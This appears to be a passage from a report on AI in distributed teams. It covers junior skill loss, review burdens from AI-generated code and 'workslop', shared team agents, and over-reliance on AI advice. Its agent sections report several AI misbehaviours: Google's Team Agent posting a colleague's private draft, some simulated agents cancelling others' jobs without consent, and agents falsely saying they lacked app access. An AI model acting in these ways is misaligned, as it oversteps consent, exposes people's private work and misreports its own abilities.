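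Engineers interviewed by Anthropic described AI both helping and hindering learning. One senior engineer was sad to get fewer questions from juniors, but thought they got better answers from Claude and learned faster. Others said that when an AI goes straight to a fault, people miss what they would have learned about the system by reading irrelevant code while searching by hand. Another engineer relied on AI mainly where he already knew what a good answer looked like, which he had learned by doing the work "the hard way".

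People need coding skills to supervise Claude, but they may lose those skills by relying on it, which Anthropic calls a "paradox of supervision". Senior staff start with the skills. A junior who directs agents from her first day may never acquire them, yet in a few years the team will expect her to catch the agents' errors.

Nagle is more optimistic, provided that companies keep hiring juniors. In a *Fortune* article cited by Eastwood, he called replacing junior employees with AI to save money a "profound strategic error". Eastwood adds that juniors who work alongside AI can build skills faster. Nagle's study found that developers with free access to Copilot worked with 22% more new programming languages. But this measures which languages appear in their projects, and Copilot may have written much of that code. Nagle compares AI to a calculator, which children get only after they learn basic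 arithmetic. Neither his study nor Anthropic's tested what people could do without the AI.

Juniors on distributed teams probably have more to lose from AI than those who share an office with their colleagues, because they can't overhear how a senior colleague handles a difficult call. Much of what they learn comes from written feedback, such as comments on a pull request. If AI lets them upload their changes without review, or answers questions that would have started a conversation with a colleague, they may get little feedback.

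Some engineers at Anthropic occasionally do a task by hand to stay in practice, even when they know Claude could do it. A team could ask the same of its juniors, or have them write down their own solution before they look at the AI's. It could also have its experts teach in the time AI frees up. If the expert in the earlier example keeps the same ten workers, AI frees 20 hours of her week. Giving each worker back the two hours of help they lost would take all 20, so the team couldn't also count that time as a saving.

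## The cost of combining and checking AI-assisted work, and who bears it

When colleagues use AI to finish work without asking an expert, someone still has to check that work, so the expert may not get her time back. AI has made code, reports and proposals much easier to write, but people still do most of the combining and checking. The people who do this often aren't the ones who saved time by using AI.

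GitHub's records of open-source projects let researchers measure how much code developers contribute and how long it waits for a decision. Core developers, who have permission to alter a project's main code, decide whether to merge a pull request (a proposed change), ask for revisions or reject it. Peripheral developers can submit pull requests but not merge them.

### More code, merged more slowly

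Song, Agarwal and Wen (2024) studied GitHub Copilot's effect on whole projects in *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development*, later published in *Information Systems Research*. The final version covers 7,637 projects from January 2021 to December 2022, before Copilot could review code. Each project had at least three active developers, who were typically volunteers working in different places.

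GitHub gave the researchers the share of each project's contributors who used Copilot each month. The comparison projects relied on coding software that didn't support it. With a technique called generalised synthetic control, the researchers estimated how each Copilot project would have developed without the tool, based on its own past and on trends in the comparison projects. Then

effect = average of (actual result − estimated result without Copilot)

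| | Change with Copilot |
| --- | --- |
| Code contributions merged | +5.9% |
| Developers contributing | +3.4% |
| Contributions per developer | +2.1% |
| Time from submission to merge | +8% |

The last row shows elapsed time, so it includes nights and weekends when nobody was working on the change. In the 2024 draft, the average wait was about six days, and 8% of that is about half a day. Despite the delay, projects merged more changes within one, three and ten days of submission than they would have without Copilot. The increase was 2.5% to 3.9% in the smaller half of projects and 6.5% to 7.9% in the larger half.

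Peripheral developers gained less than core developers, and their waiting time grew more. Song and colleagues think this is because core developers know the project's design, so they can give Copilot better context and reject suggestions that won't fit. In the draft, core developers' share of merged changes rose 3.3 percentage points from 40%.

The draft still circulates, and its headline figures of 6.5% more merged code and a 41.6% longer wait are very different from the final version's. Most of the difference probably comes from months in which a project merged nothing, which the final version excludes. When Song and colleagues included those months, the gain in merged code was 6.6%, close to the draft's figure. Such months have no waiting time to measure, but the draft seems to have counted it as zero.

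Suppose, for example, that every merged change takes six days (8,640 minutes) with or without Copilot, but Copilot raises the share of months with a merge from 80% to 84%. On the draft's logarithmic scale, a month with merges counts as about 9.1 and a month without any counts as 0, so the average rises by 0.04 × 9.1, or about 0.36. The draft would have reported this as a 36% longer wait, although every change still took six days.

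The 8% estimate of the delay is more credible but still uncertain, since other methods in the final version gave estimates from 3.6% to 14.8%. Projects were not randomly assigned to use Copilot, so those that adopted it may have differed from the others in ways the method did not account for.

The cause of the delay is also unclear. Developers discussed slightly more topics per change and went through about 1% more rounds of discussion, which seems too little to explain an 8% delay. To test whether reviewers had more to get through, the researchers controlled for the number of pull requests submitted to date, and the delay hardly shrank. But that number includes changes that reviewers dealt with long ago, so it is a poor measure of how many were waiting. A longer queue could still be part of the cause.

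### Why a little more work can mean a long wait

A simple queue shows why waiting time can grow much faster than workload. The numbers here are an illustration, not data. If changes arrive at random and some take longer to review than others, then under standard assumptions

average turnaround in days = 1 ÷ (changes the reviewer can clear per day − changes that arrive per day)

For a reviewer who can clear ten changes a day:

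| Arrivals per day | Average turnaround |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.2 days |
| 8 | 0.5 days |
| 9 | 1 day |
| 9.5 | 2 days |

Turnaround time doubles when a reviewer receives nine changes a day instead of eight, and at ten she never catches up. A reviewer with spare time can clear the backlog from a busy morning by the afternoon, while one with almost none carries it into the next week.

Turnaround gets longer when changes are harder to review, just as it does when there are more of them. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. If each review also took 11.8% more of the reviewer's time, she could clear only 8.9 changes a day. With eight changes arriving each day, the turnaround would rise from half a day to slightly more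 than one day.

Time zones add to this, because each extra round of questions may have to wait overnight.

### More reviewing for experienced developers

Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted Programming May Decrease the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, looked at who does the extra checking. Copilot's first preview, released in June 2021, officially supported only five programming languages. The researchers compared Microsoft-owned open-source projects in those languages with others in unsupported languages such as C and Java, from a year before the release to a year after. They studied 2,755 projects and, separately, 1,699 contributors.

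Core developers here are the quarter of contributors who had made the most commits (saved sets of changes) before the release. After it, they reviewed 6.5% more pull requests and made 19% fewer commits than would have been expected without it. The least active quarter made 43.5% more commits and submitted 17.7% more pull requests. Projects also needed 2.4% more rework after submission, adjusting for the number of pull requests.

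The increase in reviewing is too small to explain the drop in core developers' commits, unless the reviews were extraordinarily slow. The researchers estimate that a core developer reviewed about ten more pull requests a year and made 164 fewer commits. Core developers also submitted only about nine fewer pull requests a year, from a base of 160. Some of them may therefore have been saving their work in larger batches, which would lower the number of commits without lowering output. Others may have moved to private projects.

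Xu and colleagues' study also conflicts with Song and colleagues' study, in which core developers' output rose. Song and colleagues' draft found no significant increase in reported problems relative to project size, whereas Xu and colleagues take the extra rework as a sign of lower quality. The two studies define core developers differently, and Xu and colleagues couldn't see who used Copilot, so they inferred exposure to it from programming language.

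Who has the tool may also matter. Hoffmann and colleagues found that maintainers with free Copilot shifted towards writing code. A maintainer whose contributors have Copilot may instead get more code to review. In most projects both happen at once, and none of these studies separates the two effects.

### Pull requests from agents

Current AI agents can write a whole code change and open the pull request. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites GitHub's figure of more than 17 million pull requests a month from agents in June 2026. It also cites Faros AI, which used data from 22,000 developers to compare the periods when their organisations used AI least and most. In the high-use periods, the median time in review was 441.5% longer, and developers merged 31.3% more pull requests without any review.

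Faros sells software for analysing developers' work, and the two periods probably differed in more than AI use. Still, a fivefold increase in waiting time isn't implausible, since turnaround time in the queue above grows that much when arrivals rise from five to nine a day.

In public projects, however, agent pull requests seem to merge faster than human ones. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the median agent pull request took less time to merge than the median human one in every month since about May 2025. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports faster merging for all five agents it covers, although pull requests from four of them drew more comments on average than human ones. Agent pull requests may merge faster because people give agents smaller and better-defined tasks.

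Many pull requests from AI agents also get little scrutiny. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers about 33,600 of them in popular projects, and 61% had no recorded review. Of the rest, 59% were reviewed only by other agents, 10% only by people, and 31% by both. People check more changes than these figures show, because maintainers can read a change without leaving a comment. Review also seems to be improving, since *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports a steady fall in the share of agent pull requests without a review.

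Merge times also leave out the hours that reviewers spend on changes they reject, and how much longer human contributors wait because reviewers are busy with agents' work. Some of the worst-affected projects may be missing from the data. GitHub now lets maintainers limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open, or turn pull requests off, and *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* points out that a project that turns them off disappears from later samples. The web browser project Ladybird accepts code only from its own maintainers.

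Such limits shift part of the burden to newcomers. A study of 294 projects, cited by Rahman and colleagues, estimates that pressure from AI-generated contributions lowered one-time contributors' merge rate by 18%. Some of these contributors probably submitted poor work, but others had simply contributed at a bad time.

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people with code-review experience in 31 countries. Most didn't want a ban on AI-written changes, but their willingness to review them depended on several conditions. They wanted a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, evidence beyond automated tests, and a person who would answer questions and look after the code once it was merged. The researchers call whatever the author leaves out "reviewability debt", because the reviewer has to supply it. These are stated preferences, and tired reviewers with many open requests may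 behave differently.

Projects' written rules are similar. In a study of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects, also cited by Rahman and colleagues, 118 had a policy on AI. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure.

### Workslop

Nobody has to approve an office memo before it reaches its readers, so the cost of a bad one is rarely recorded. "Workslop" is AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward, so the reader has to supply it. The term comes from BetterUp Labs and the Stanford Social Media Lab, which surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers in August and September 2025. According to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025), 40% of respondents had received workslop, and 18% of AI users admitted to sending it. Fortune (2025) reported that peers were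 the most common source, while 18% came from direct reports and 16% from managers or above.

The best-known results are that recipients spent nearly two hours dealing with each case, and that this cost $186 per employee per month. BetterUp's Alex Liebscher told AB magazine that the two hours were only about 20 minutes more than if the sender hadn't used AI. If the $186 covers the full two hours, AI added about $30 of it.

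Even that figure depends on recipients' guesses about how long the same job would have taken without AI. It also leaves out AI-written documents that saved their readers time, since the survey asked about bad ones. On the page that describes the survey's method, BetterUp also presents its own coaching platform as the remedy.

Other surveys give larger figures, and companies with something to sell ran several of them:

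- Zapier, which sells automation software, surveyed more than 1,100 US workers who use AI. They spent an average of 4.5 hours a week correcting or redoing AI output, according to ITPro's *Workers are wasting half a day each week fixing AI ‘workslop’*, yet 92% said AI made them more productive. Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week* (2026) adds that 35% spent five hours or more.
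- Zety, a résumé platform, found that two-thirds of employees spend "up to six hours" a week on such repairs, as Fair Play Talks reported. That range would include someone who spends ten minutes.
- In the University of Melbourne's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, researchers describe their own survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries. More than a quarter said AI had increased their workload, pressure and time on mundane tasks, and 55% had passed off AI-generated material as their own.

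Zapier's 4.5 hours may be mostly time people spend fixing drafts they asked AI to write. This is a normal part of using the tool, and judging by the 92%, most of them still benefit overall. The time matters more here when it is spent by a colleague who never chose to use AI for the task.

Some workers complain that when co-workers save time with AI, the reader is left with more work. Choudhuri and colleagues asked Microsoft employees what they expect from co-workers who share AI-supported work, and 187 respondents (18.9%) raised this theme, which the researchers call "Your saving is the reader's bill". Microsoft sells AI assistants, so it has little reason to exaggerate the problem. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of online discussions, reports the same complaint from developers. It also describes people who submit AI output without understanding it well enough to judge it.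 People who discuss AI slop online are presumably more annoyed than average, and neither study shows how much time is lost.

### Who keeps the gain

A team can come out ahead after coordination, checking and repair while some of its members lose. In the clinic software example, the team saved five hours with co-pilots. An equally invented split of those hours might look like this:

| Hours | Saved in making | Saved in coordination | Extra checking | Repair | Net |
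| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer researcher | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +7 |
| Product lead and designer | 6 | 1 | 0 | 2 | +5 |
| Engineers | 5 | 0 | 5 | 7 | −7 |
| Team | 18 | 1 | 5 | 9 | +5 |

The researcher who posted the faulty summary gained the most. The engineers lost a working day between them, even though they also had co-pilots. If the lead asks each member whether AI saves them time, three of the five will say yes. The table leaves out the clinics' empty slots, although in Vargo and Lusch's terms the feature was supposed to create value at the clinics.

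A person deciding whether to send an AI-written document weighs the effort saved against the downsides for themselves, but doesn't count the readers' time. If a memo saves its author an hour but takes each of five readers an extra 15 minutes, the team loses 15 minutes overall. Distributed teams are more exposed to this problem because they put more of their work in writing and because authors can't see when readers are struggling.

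A real saving goes to whoever can claim it. The worker keeps it if she finishes earlier. In Dillon and colleagues' experiment, for example, regular Copilot users spent less time on email outside working hours. Her employer gets it by raising her targets or hiring fewer people, and customers get some if the firm lowers its prices or improves its product. None of the studies in this section measures wages, profits or prices, so they can't show how the gain was divided.

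The extra work of combining and checking AI-assisted output can fall on people who aren't paid for it. A salaried reviewer may work later, and because her extra hours don't appear on any invoice, her employer has no figure that would prompt it to object. Volunteer maintainers aren't paid for the extra hours either, while companies that build on their software get the added features free. This creates an incentive to overestimate what AI saves, even when everyone reports their own hours honestly.

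### When AI does the checking too

AI may also reduce the work of checking, in which case much of this imbalance could be temporary. The 2021 and 2022 studies of Copilot can't show whether it does, because that tool only helped to write code. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, agents wrote 72% of the review comments on agents' pull requests. AI can also carry out a reviewer's requests. Rahman and colleagues cite a Google system whose machine-generated edits dealt with 7.5% of reviewers' comments, and research in which another method implemented up to 31%.

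A modest increase in submissions can cause a long delay, and a modest improvement in checking could undo it. If nine changes arrive each day and AI helps the reviewer clear 12 a day instead of ten, turnaround falls from a day to a third of a day. Sending two of the nine back to their authors before she sees them would have the same effect.

How much less effort checking takes will depend on what there is to check against. A computer can run a test suite thousands of times at little expense, and an AI reviewer can compare code with a specification. Neither would have helped the clinic team, because its code matched the specification and the specification was wrong. An AI reviewer could have discovered this only by reading the original interviews or asking somebody who knew the clinics.

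AI reviewers also produce comments that people have to read. If half the warnings are false alarms, a maintainer has to check the comments as well as the code, and may be slower than before. One way to limit this is to run the AI review before submission and have the author deal with the results. The false alarms then take up the time of the author, who has just saved time by using AI.

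## Sharing one AI agent across a team

A shared agent works in the team's channels, so the people who check its output can also see the requests behind it. But it has access to what many people have written, and their files rarely indicate which information they would rather keep private.

### How an agent joins a team

Google built an AI teammate called Team Agent and tried it on its own staff. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, describe how a team set it up:

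1. The agent has its own account, as a new employee would. It can post in chats, edit shared documents and file bug reports (records of software faults) under its own name.
2. Each team member signs a consent agreement. An administrator then chooses which folders, documents and bug lists the agent can open, and members can give it access to further files as they would a colleague.
3. Each team has a separate copy of the agent with its own memory, and can give it standing instructions.
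4. The agent acts when someone tags it, but it can also act unprompted. After reading a chat it might file a bug, schedule a meeting, start a document or point out that work has departed from an earlier decision.
5. The team can list the members to whom the agent may send private messages. The software keeps private conversations out of the material the agent draws on in group chats.
6. Anyone can add the tag #NoAgent to a message, document or bug to stop the agent from reading it. The team can also remove the agent from a chat at any time.

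Claude Tag, the shared assistant for Slack, limits access and memory by channel instead of by team. According to Anthropic, its maker, administrators decide which tools and data Claude can use in each channel, and its memories stay within the channels they specify. A Claude set up for sales therefore doesn't pass memories to one set up for engineering. With permission, Claude can learn from other channels, but it doesn't report information from private ones. Anthropic's account describes how the controls should work and includes little about how well they work in daily use.

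### What went wrong at Google

More than 20 teams at one distributed company used Team Agent over five months, including researchers, product teams and technical support staff. People and the agent exchanged over 41,000 conversational turns, about a quarter of them from the agent. The study also included video interviews in June and July 2026 with 17 people from 11 of the teams. Eleven of the interviewees were software engineers, and eight had used the agent for a month or less. The technical description doesn't name the underlying model.

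Many of the failures happened because team members hadn't written down things they all knew. Team Agent treated every file in a shared folder as equally current, so it cited outdated or speculative notes in live discussions. One participant described it as "overconfidently talking about it like it's the law of the land". It also compared versions of documents and left comments wherever they conflicted, although a new version is supposed to differ from an old one. Developers on one team spent part of their morning dealing with the many notifications this produced. These problems matter more for teams that rely heavily on documents.

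On another team, the agent tagged a vice-president in 16 bug reports. The vice-president worked in the wider organisation but had no role in fixing the team's bugs. A new employee might have made the same mistake once, but a colleague would probably have corrected them before they repeated it.

A third participant had saved an unfinished poster in the team's shared folder. When a colleague asked in the chat how the poster was going, the participant replied that it was looking good and that they couldn't wait to show everyone. Team Agent then posted a link to it. This broke no access rule, because the folder was shared. The poster had stayed private only because people don't usually go through a colleague's drafts uninvited.

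Team Agent also treated debate as conflict. One participant recalled it interrupting lively discussions to offer a meeting between two people who were only adding points of view. Another said this was worse than ordinary noise because someone then has to turn down a meeting with a colleague that neither of them wanted.

The shared agent privately messaged one person to object to the mood of a sarcastic joke. Some participants felt watched after such messages, and one felt a need to be "super positive all the time". Others moved sensitive conversations to chats without the agent. In 2023, members of the remote-first software organisation that Xiao and colleagues studied had hoped for AI that would discreetly flag when a colleague was falling behind, though one of them warned that somebody could be fired over a misread signal.

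The agent had no clear boss either. One participant compared it to an intern taking instructions from nine people. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that most language models are designed to satisfy one dominant user. Its benchmark, *Muses-Bench*, tests what models do when users with different authority give conflicting orders, when one user asks for another's data, and when several users need to agree on a meeting. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 85.6%, and no model exceeded 64.8% on arranging meetings. Newer models may do better. At Google, people sometimes couldn't tell whether the agent had taken in even a simple order. One participant told it to respond less and it agreed, but the participant couldn't see what had changed in its memory.

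The agent's attempts to help could also stop people from helping. When someone asked a question in a group chat and Team Agent reacted, colleagues assumed the question was being handled and didn't reply, so the person who needed help got only the agent's reaction.

### What the teams gained

The agent's best results also came from acting unprompted and having access to the whole chat. One engineer had posted a design document that got lost in the chat. A month later, a technical lead asked Team Agent for design documents. It found this one, and the lead approved it. The agent also found a bug in a way that one participant thought no person would have tried. When another participant's work had drifted from the team's plan, the agent sent them a private message, which they appreciated.

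The same action could be welcome in one team and annoying in another. A suggestion to hold a meeting irritated the people in the lively debate, but another participant welcomed it when a chat had gone back and forth for too long. In a channel with 1,500 people, the agent asked two users who were taking over the conversation to move to a side thread, and an observer thought it handled this well. The agent could count messages in each case, but the count doesn't show whether people are stuck or enjoying themselves.

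Several participants wanted to give the agent more freedom to act only as it proved itself, as they would with a new hire. One team gave it only low-stakes tasks in an internal chat, where colleagues could easily correct it. This seems sensible, but success on early tasks may not predict success on later ones. Participants found that the agent had a mix of strengths and weaknesses they seldom see in people, so a good record at debugging doesn't show that it will leave a colleague's draft alone.

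Qadri and colleagues didn't measure how often the agent helped or got in the way, so its eleven thousand responses could include a few dozen blunders or a few thousand. The study had no comparison teams and didn't measure output, and the reports of people using the chat less rest on participants' impressions. The teams had agreed to take part, although one participant felt the agent had been "thrust upon us", and they worked at a company where staff are used to trying new AI. People elsewhere might be less patient with the agent.

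All the researchers worked for Google, and some had built the agent. The interviewers had no part in building it, and they sought out people who disliked it. They kept the raw interviews from the developers, who reviewed the paper and contributed to the technical description. The findings are unflattering, so Google's interest doesn't seem to have softened them much.

### Why more access is both useful and risky

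The barrier between private and group chats protected people, but it also made the agent less useful. One participant compared the agent unfavourably with a good human programme manager, who uses what people say in private to guide the group without repeating it. Team Agent couldn't do this because its developers had prevented it from using private conversations in the group.

In an invented example from the clinic software team, the researcher in Vancouver tells a shared agent privately that one clinic will probably cancel its contract. The next day, an engineer in Bengaluru asks the agent in the team channel whether to start on a feature that only this clinic wants. If a barrier keeps information from private chats out of the team channel, the agent has no reason to advise against it, and the engineer may waste two days. Without the barrier, the agent might tell the whole team about the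 likely cancellation. A tactful colleague would suggest starting with something else, or talking to the researcher first.

A simple rule shows what the agent would have to estimate. If sharing something brings a benefit *b* when it is welcome and does harm *h* when it isn't, then sharing is worthwhile on average only if

chance that sharing is welcome > h ÷ (b + h)

Suppose the link to the poster would save a colleague two minutes, and the embarrassment of showing it too early is as bad as losing 18 minutes. The agent should then post the link only if it is at least 90% likely to be welcome. Sharing a remark about somebody's job application could do far more harm, so the agent would need to be almost certain that it was welcome. File permissions show who can open a document, but they are weak evidence about whether its author wants people to see it now.

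The agent could ask the author before sharing information, although across time zones the answer may not come until the next day. People can't always judge this either. One participant said that even engineers sometimes couldn't tell what to share broadly and what to keep within the team.

A model can also protect privacy by being unhelpful, since one that refused every request would never leak anything. On Muses-Bench, a small model called Grok-3-Mini scored 99.6% for privacy but 60.1% for usefulness.

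The teams at Google mostly dealt with the risk by withholding information from the agent. Some had connected one agent, with one memory, to several chats of different sizes. A participant worried that it would carry information from a 20-person space into one with 1,500 people. Another team moved talk about hiring to a channel the agent couldn't read.

Each such move leaves the agent only partly informed, like the chatbot in the pilot experiment that had only one member's sheet. It also prevents colleagues outside the side channel from reading the discussion the next morning, even if nobody meant to exclude them.

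### One shared agent or one each

A team could avoid some of these problems by giving each member an agent and letting the agents negotiate. Nobody seems to have compared the two arrangements in real teams, but Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared them in simulations. They tested up to five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, in 77 scenarios across four settings:

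- Between four and 16 researchers have jobs to run overnight on a shared AI budget that is too small for all of them.
- Four programmers each want a code change fixed and merged before a release deadline, but the machines that test the changes can't get through them all in time.
- Urgent patients call a fully booked clinic. To fit one in, an agent has to move a routine appointment, find it a new time and tell the other patient.
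- Groups of four to 16 people order food or book a trip together, and one of them has a special request, such as eating early because of medication.

In one version, a single coordinator agent received everyone's requests. In another, each person had their own agent, and the agents could message one another. The scores below are percentages of the best possible result, except for the clinic, where they are the percentage of urgent cases in which the patient got an appointment in time and the patient they displaced got a new one.

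| | Opus 5: one agent for all | Opus 5: one agent each | Sonnet 5: one agent for all | Sonnet 5: one agent each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overnight budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Release deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the group orders and bookings, the coordinator met the special request about twice as often as separate agents did.

Separate agents failed for different reasons in each setting. With the overnight budget, many never did anything, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66% to 10% as groups grew from four agents to 16. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent roughly four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Groups with such takeovers usually scored higher, so a group can score well even when some of its members lose out.

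With the orders and bookings, the problem was unread messages. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the special request, but in a third to a half of cases it placed the order before the request had reached its context (the text a model works from). Groups honoured the request 19–36% of the time in those cases, compared with 56–68% when the message had arrived in time. Distributed teams do much the same when they settle something while a colleague's objection sits unread in an inbox.

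The clinic results suggest that a good shared record can be more useful than conversation. When Opus 5 agents could use the shared patient notes and calendar but couldn't message each other, they succeeded 81% of the time, compared with about 70% when they could do both. As with the human groups choosing a host city, missing information usually wasn't the problem. When facts about a patient arrived over several calls, one agent had all of them by the end in 80% of the cases that Opus 5 groups failed.

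Most of the gap closed when Paliskara and colleagues gave the agents better rules:

- For the overnight budget, they added a lead agent and told it to rank jobs by value. Groups of four and eight then beat the coordinator, but groups of 16 did not.
- Before the release deadline, Opus 5 agents that knew the release manager's priorities reached about 97% even without a lead.
- At the clinic, instructions to book urgent patients the same day, use information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call raised Opus 5's success rate from 71% to 95%. The coordinator's 84% seems to have come without those instructions, so this doesn't show that separate agents are better.
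- For the group orders, the researchers blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. In reruns of failed Opus 5 cases, 73% then honoured the request, compared with 46% in reruns without the block.

A single agent seems to work better mainly because it has all the requests in one place and has to weigh them against each other. Separate agents can get some of this advantage from explicit priorities and a rule to read messages before acting. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one treats another as a tool with a defined job, but have trouble when they are peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), two models working together did worse than one alone.

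The simulations can't show whether real people would trust the coordinator with the information it needs. The coordinator received every request in full, and the simulated users never hid drafts, moved to side channels or resented messages about tone, which were the problems that limited Team Agent. The researchers also decided how much each job was worth, whereas colleagues may disagree about whose work matters most.

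Real teams also have some advantages over the simulated groups. Their members normally share a goal, while each simulated user had only their own. A person who sees an agent cancelling a colleague's job can also step in. The paper's claims about consent and invented facts rest on judgements made by Claude models, which the researchers didn't check against human judgements. The work came out of an Anthropic fellowship programme, and Anthropic sells a shared agent, though it also sells personal ones.

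The choice matters because companies now sell both. Paliskara and colleagues mention OpenAI's Dots, which gives each person an agent in a space shared with teammates. Every (2026), a media company that also makes AI tools, gave each employee an agent in Slack and soon found the agents more frustrating than useful. Some wrongly said they had no connection to an app, and the agents needed constant upkeep. ClawBeat's *Why We Replaced Personal Agents With One for the Whole Company* (2026) reports that Every later switched to a single agent, partly because staff often found it useful to borrow a colleague's specialised one. Every was still deciding how much the shared agent should do unprompted. This is one company's account of its own product, and the main problem was unreliable software, which a shared agent can have too.

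### A research sprint with private assistants

*We Ran a Research Sprint With AI*, subtitled "The AI worked. The research didn't," describes the 100-minute session at Microsoft. The three teams used their AI tools mostly in private, and an observer in each team recorded what happened to the output.

The observers logged 33 uses of AI. The teams accepted one result as it was and changed five, and the observers recorded no decision for the other 27. People may have decided privately, or the observers may have been too busy to note the decisions, so the missing records don't prove that nobody checked the output. But the teams' own accounts suggest that checking suffered. Two teams admitted that they had "plowed ahead instead of vetting", and a participant in the third complained of having no time to absorb the results and make informed decisions.

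Team members also had trouble coordinating their work. One team left one member to combine everyone's results, and in another, some members waited while others chose a dataset. "AI is a multiplier for personal work, not team work," one participant wrote. About half an hour in, one team decided to design its experiment without AI. When asked what they would change, all three teams wanted to work through the stages one after another instead of in parallel.

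Meanwhile, an automated system produced a complete draft on the same problem with no human help. Nobody scored the quality of that draft or the teams' papers, so the statement that "the research didn't" work reflects the participants' impressions. The session is a single case that suggests what to test, as the researchers who ran it say.

They propose tools that connect people's working material and make the team review important claims together, but they haven't tested them. Using one AI together may not be enough. They cite a field experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, in which some pairs talked through a task and then had Copilot draft a document from the transcript. Those documents scored about five points lower on a 22-point scale, and the pairs were less likely to finish one. Differences in session times and dropout make the result hard to interpret, and the grading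 was sensitive to length. Still, these pairs shared a conversation and a draft, which is much of what the researchers at Microsoft had asked for.

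## When teams rely too much on AI

Two of the three teams in Microsoft's research sprint admitted that they had gone ahead without checking their AI tools' results. This did harm only where the results were wrong, so researchers look separately at what people do when an AI is right and when it is wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) gives the usual definitions: over-reliance is failing to correct a wrong AI prediction, and under-reliance is failing to accept a right one.

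### How people can make an AI's answers worse

Suppose an AI gives advice on yes-or-no decisions and is right with probability *p*. People accept its right advice with probability *a* and its wrong advice with probability *b*. With only two options, anyone who rejects wrong advice ends up with the right answer, so

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

Here *b* measures over-reliance and 1 − *a* measures under-reliance. The numbers in the table are invented.

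| | AI alone (*p*) | Right advice accepted (*a*) | Wrong advice accepted (*b*) | People and AI together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good AI, weak checking | 90% | 95% | 60% | 89.5% |
| Good AI, better checking | 90% | 95% | 30% | 92.5% |
| Excellent AI, better checking | 99% | 95% | 30% | 94.8% |
| Excellent AI, every error caught | 99% | 95% | 0% | 95.1% |

Over 1,000 decisions, the weak checkers correct 40 of the good AI's 100 errors, but they also overrule it on 45 of the 900 decisions it got right. They would have done slightly better by accepting all its decisions. The better checkers correct 70 errors and also overrule 45 right decisions, so they improve on the AI.

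When the better checkers review the work of an excellent AI, they make its results worse. They still overrule about 50 right answers, but the AI makes only ten errors, so even catching all ten would not make up for the right answers lost. To improve on this AI while accepting 30% of its errors, they would have to accept more than 99.3% of its right answers.

A better AI also gives people less practice at spotting its mistakes. Someone who makes 50 such decisions a week sees five wrong answers a week from the good AI, but only one every two weeks from the excellent one.

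People also have less reason to check AI answers when errors are rare or when colleagues would do much of the rework. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and would prevent three hours of rework if the answer is wrong. When one answer in ten is wrong, the check saves 18 minutes of rework on average, so it is worth doing. When one in 25 is wrong, it saves about seven minutes, so skipping it is sensible. If colleagues would do two thirds of the rework, the check saves the person who makes it only six minutes, even when one answer in ten is wrong.

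People may accept a wrong answer from an AI when they would have given the same answer anyway, so a high *b* doesn't prove that the AI misled anyone. An experiment needs a comparison group that works without AI to tell these cases apart.

### Worse than the better of the two

Complementarity means that people and AI together do better than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested for it by combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the experiments used AI that makes predictions or classifies things, not generative AI. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone.

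The shortfall came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options. On these, people and AI together did 0.27 SD worse than the better of the two alone. When the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, they did 0.19 SD better. That gain rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes a lot of routine filling-in, which people can leave to an AI, but in most of the decision experiments the AI gave a complete answer and a person decided whether to take it.

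It also mattered who was better at the task. Combinations gained 0.46 SD where people were better than the AI, and lost 0.54 SD where the AI was better. One team of researchers had used the same set-up for several tasks, including these two:

| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

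People who know birds can probably also tell when an AI has misidentified one. Participants judging the hotel reviews did barely better than chance, so they had little basis for overruling the AI. The formula gives 69% if, for example, they accepted 85% of its right advice and 74% of its wrong advice.

On the measures the researchers used, the average experiment would therefore have got better results by leaving the task to people or AI alone, whichever performed better. People still did considerably better with AI than without it. The researchers identified the better performer after the results were in, but a team often can't know in advance which it will be. Where the law or a client requires a human decision, the only relevant comparison is with people alone. The analysis leaves out tasks that neither people nor AI could do alone, and only three of the experiments assigned people and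 AI separate parts of the task in advance, as a team might.

Later work has partly challenged and partly supported the result. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken by themselves, showed no overall effect.

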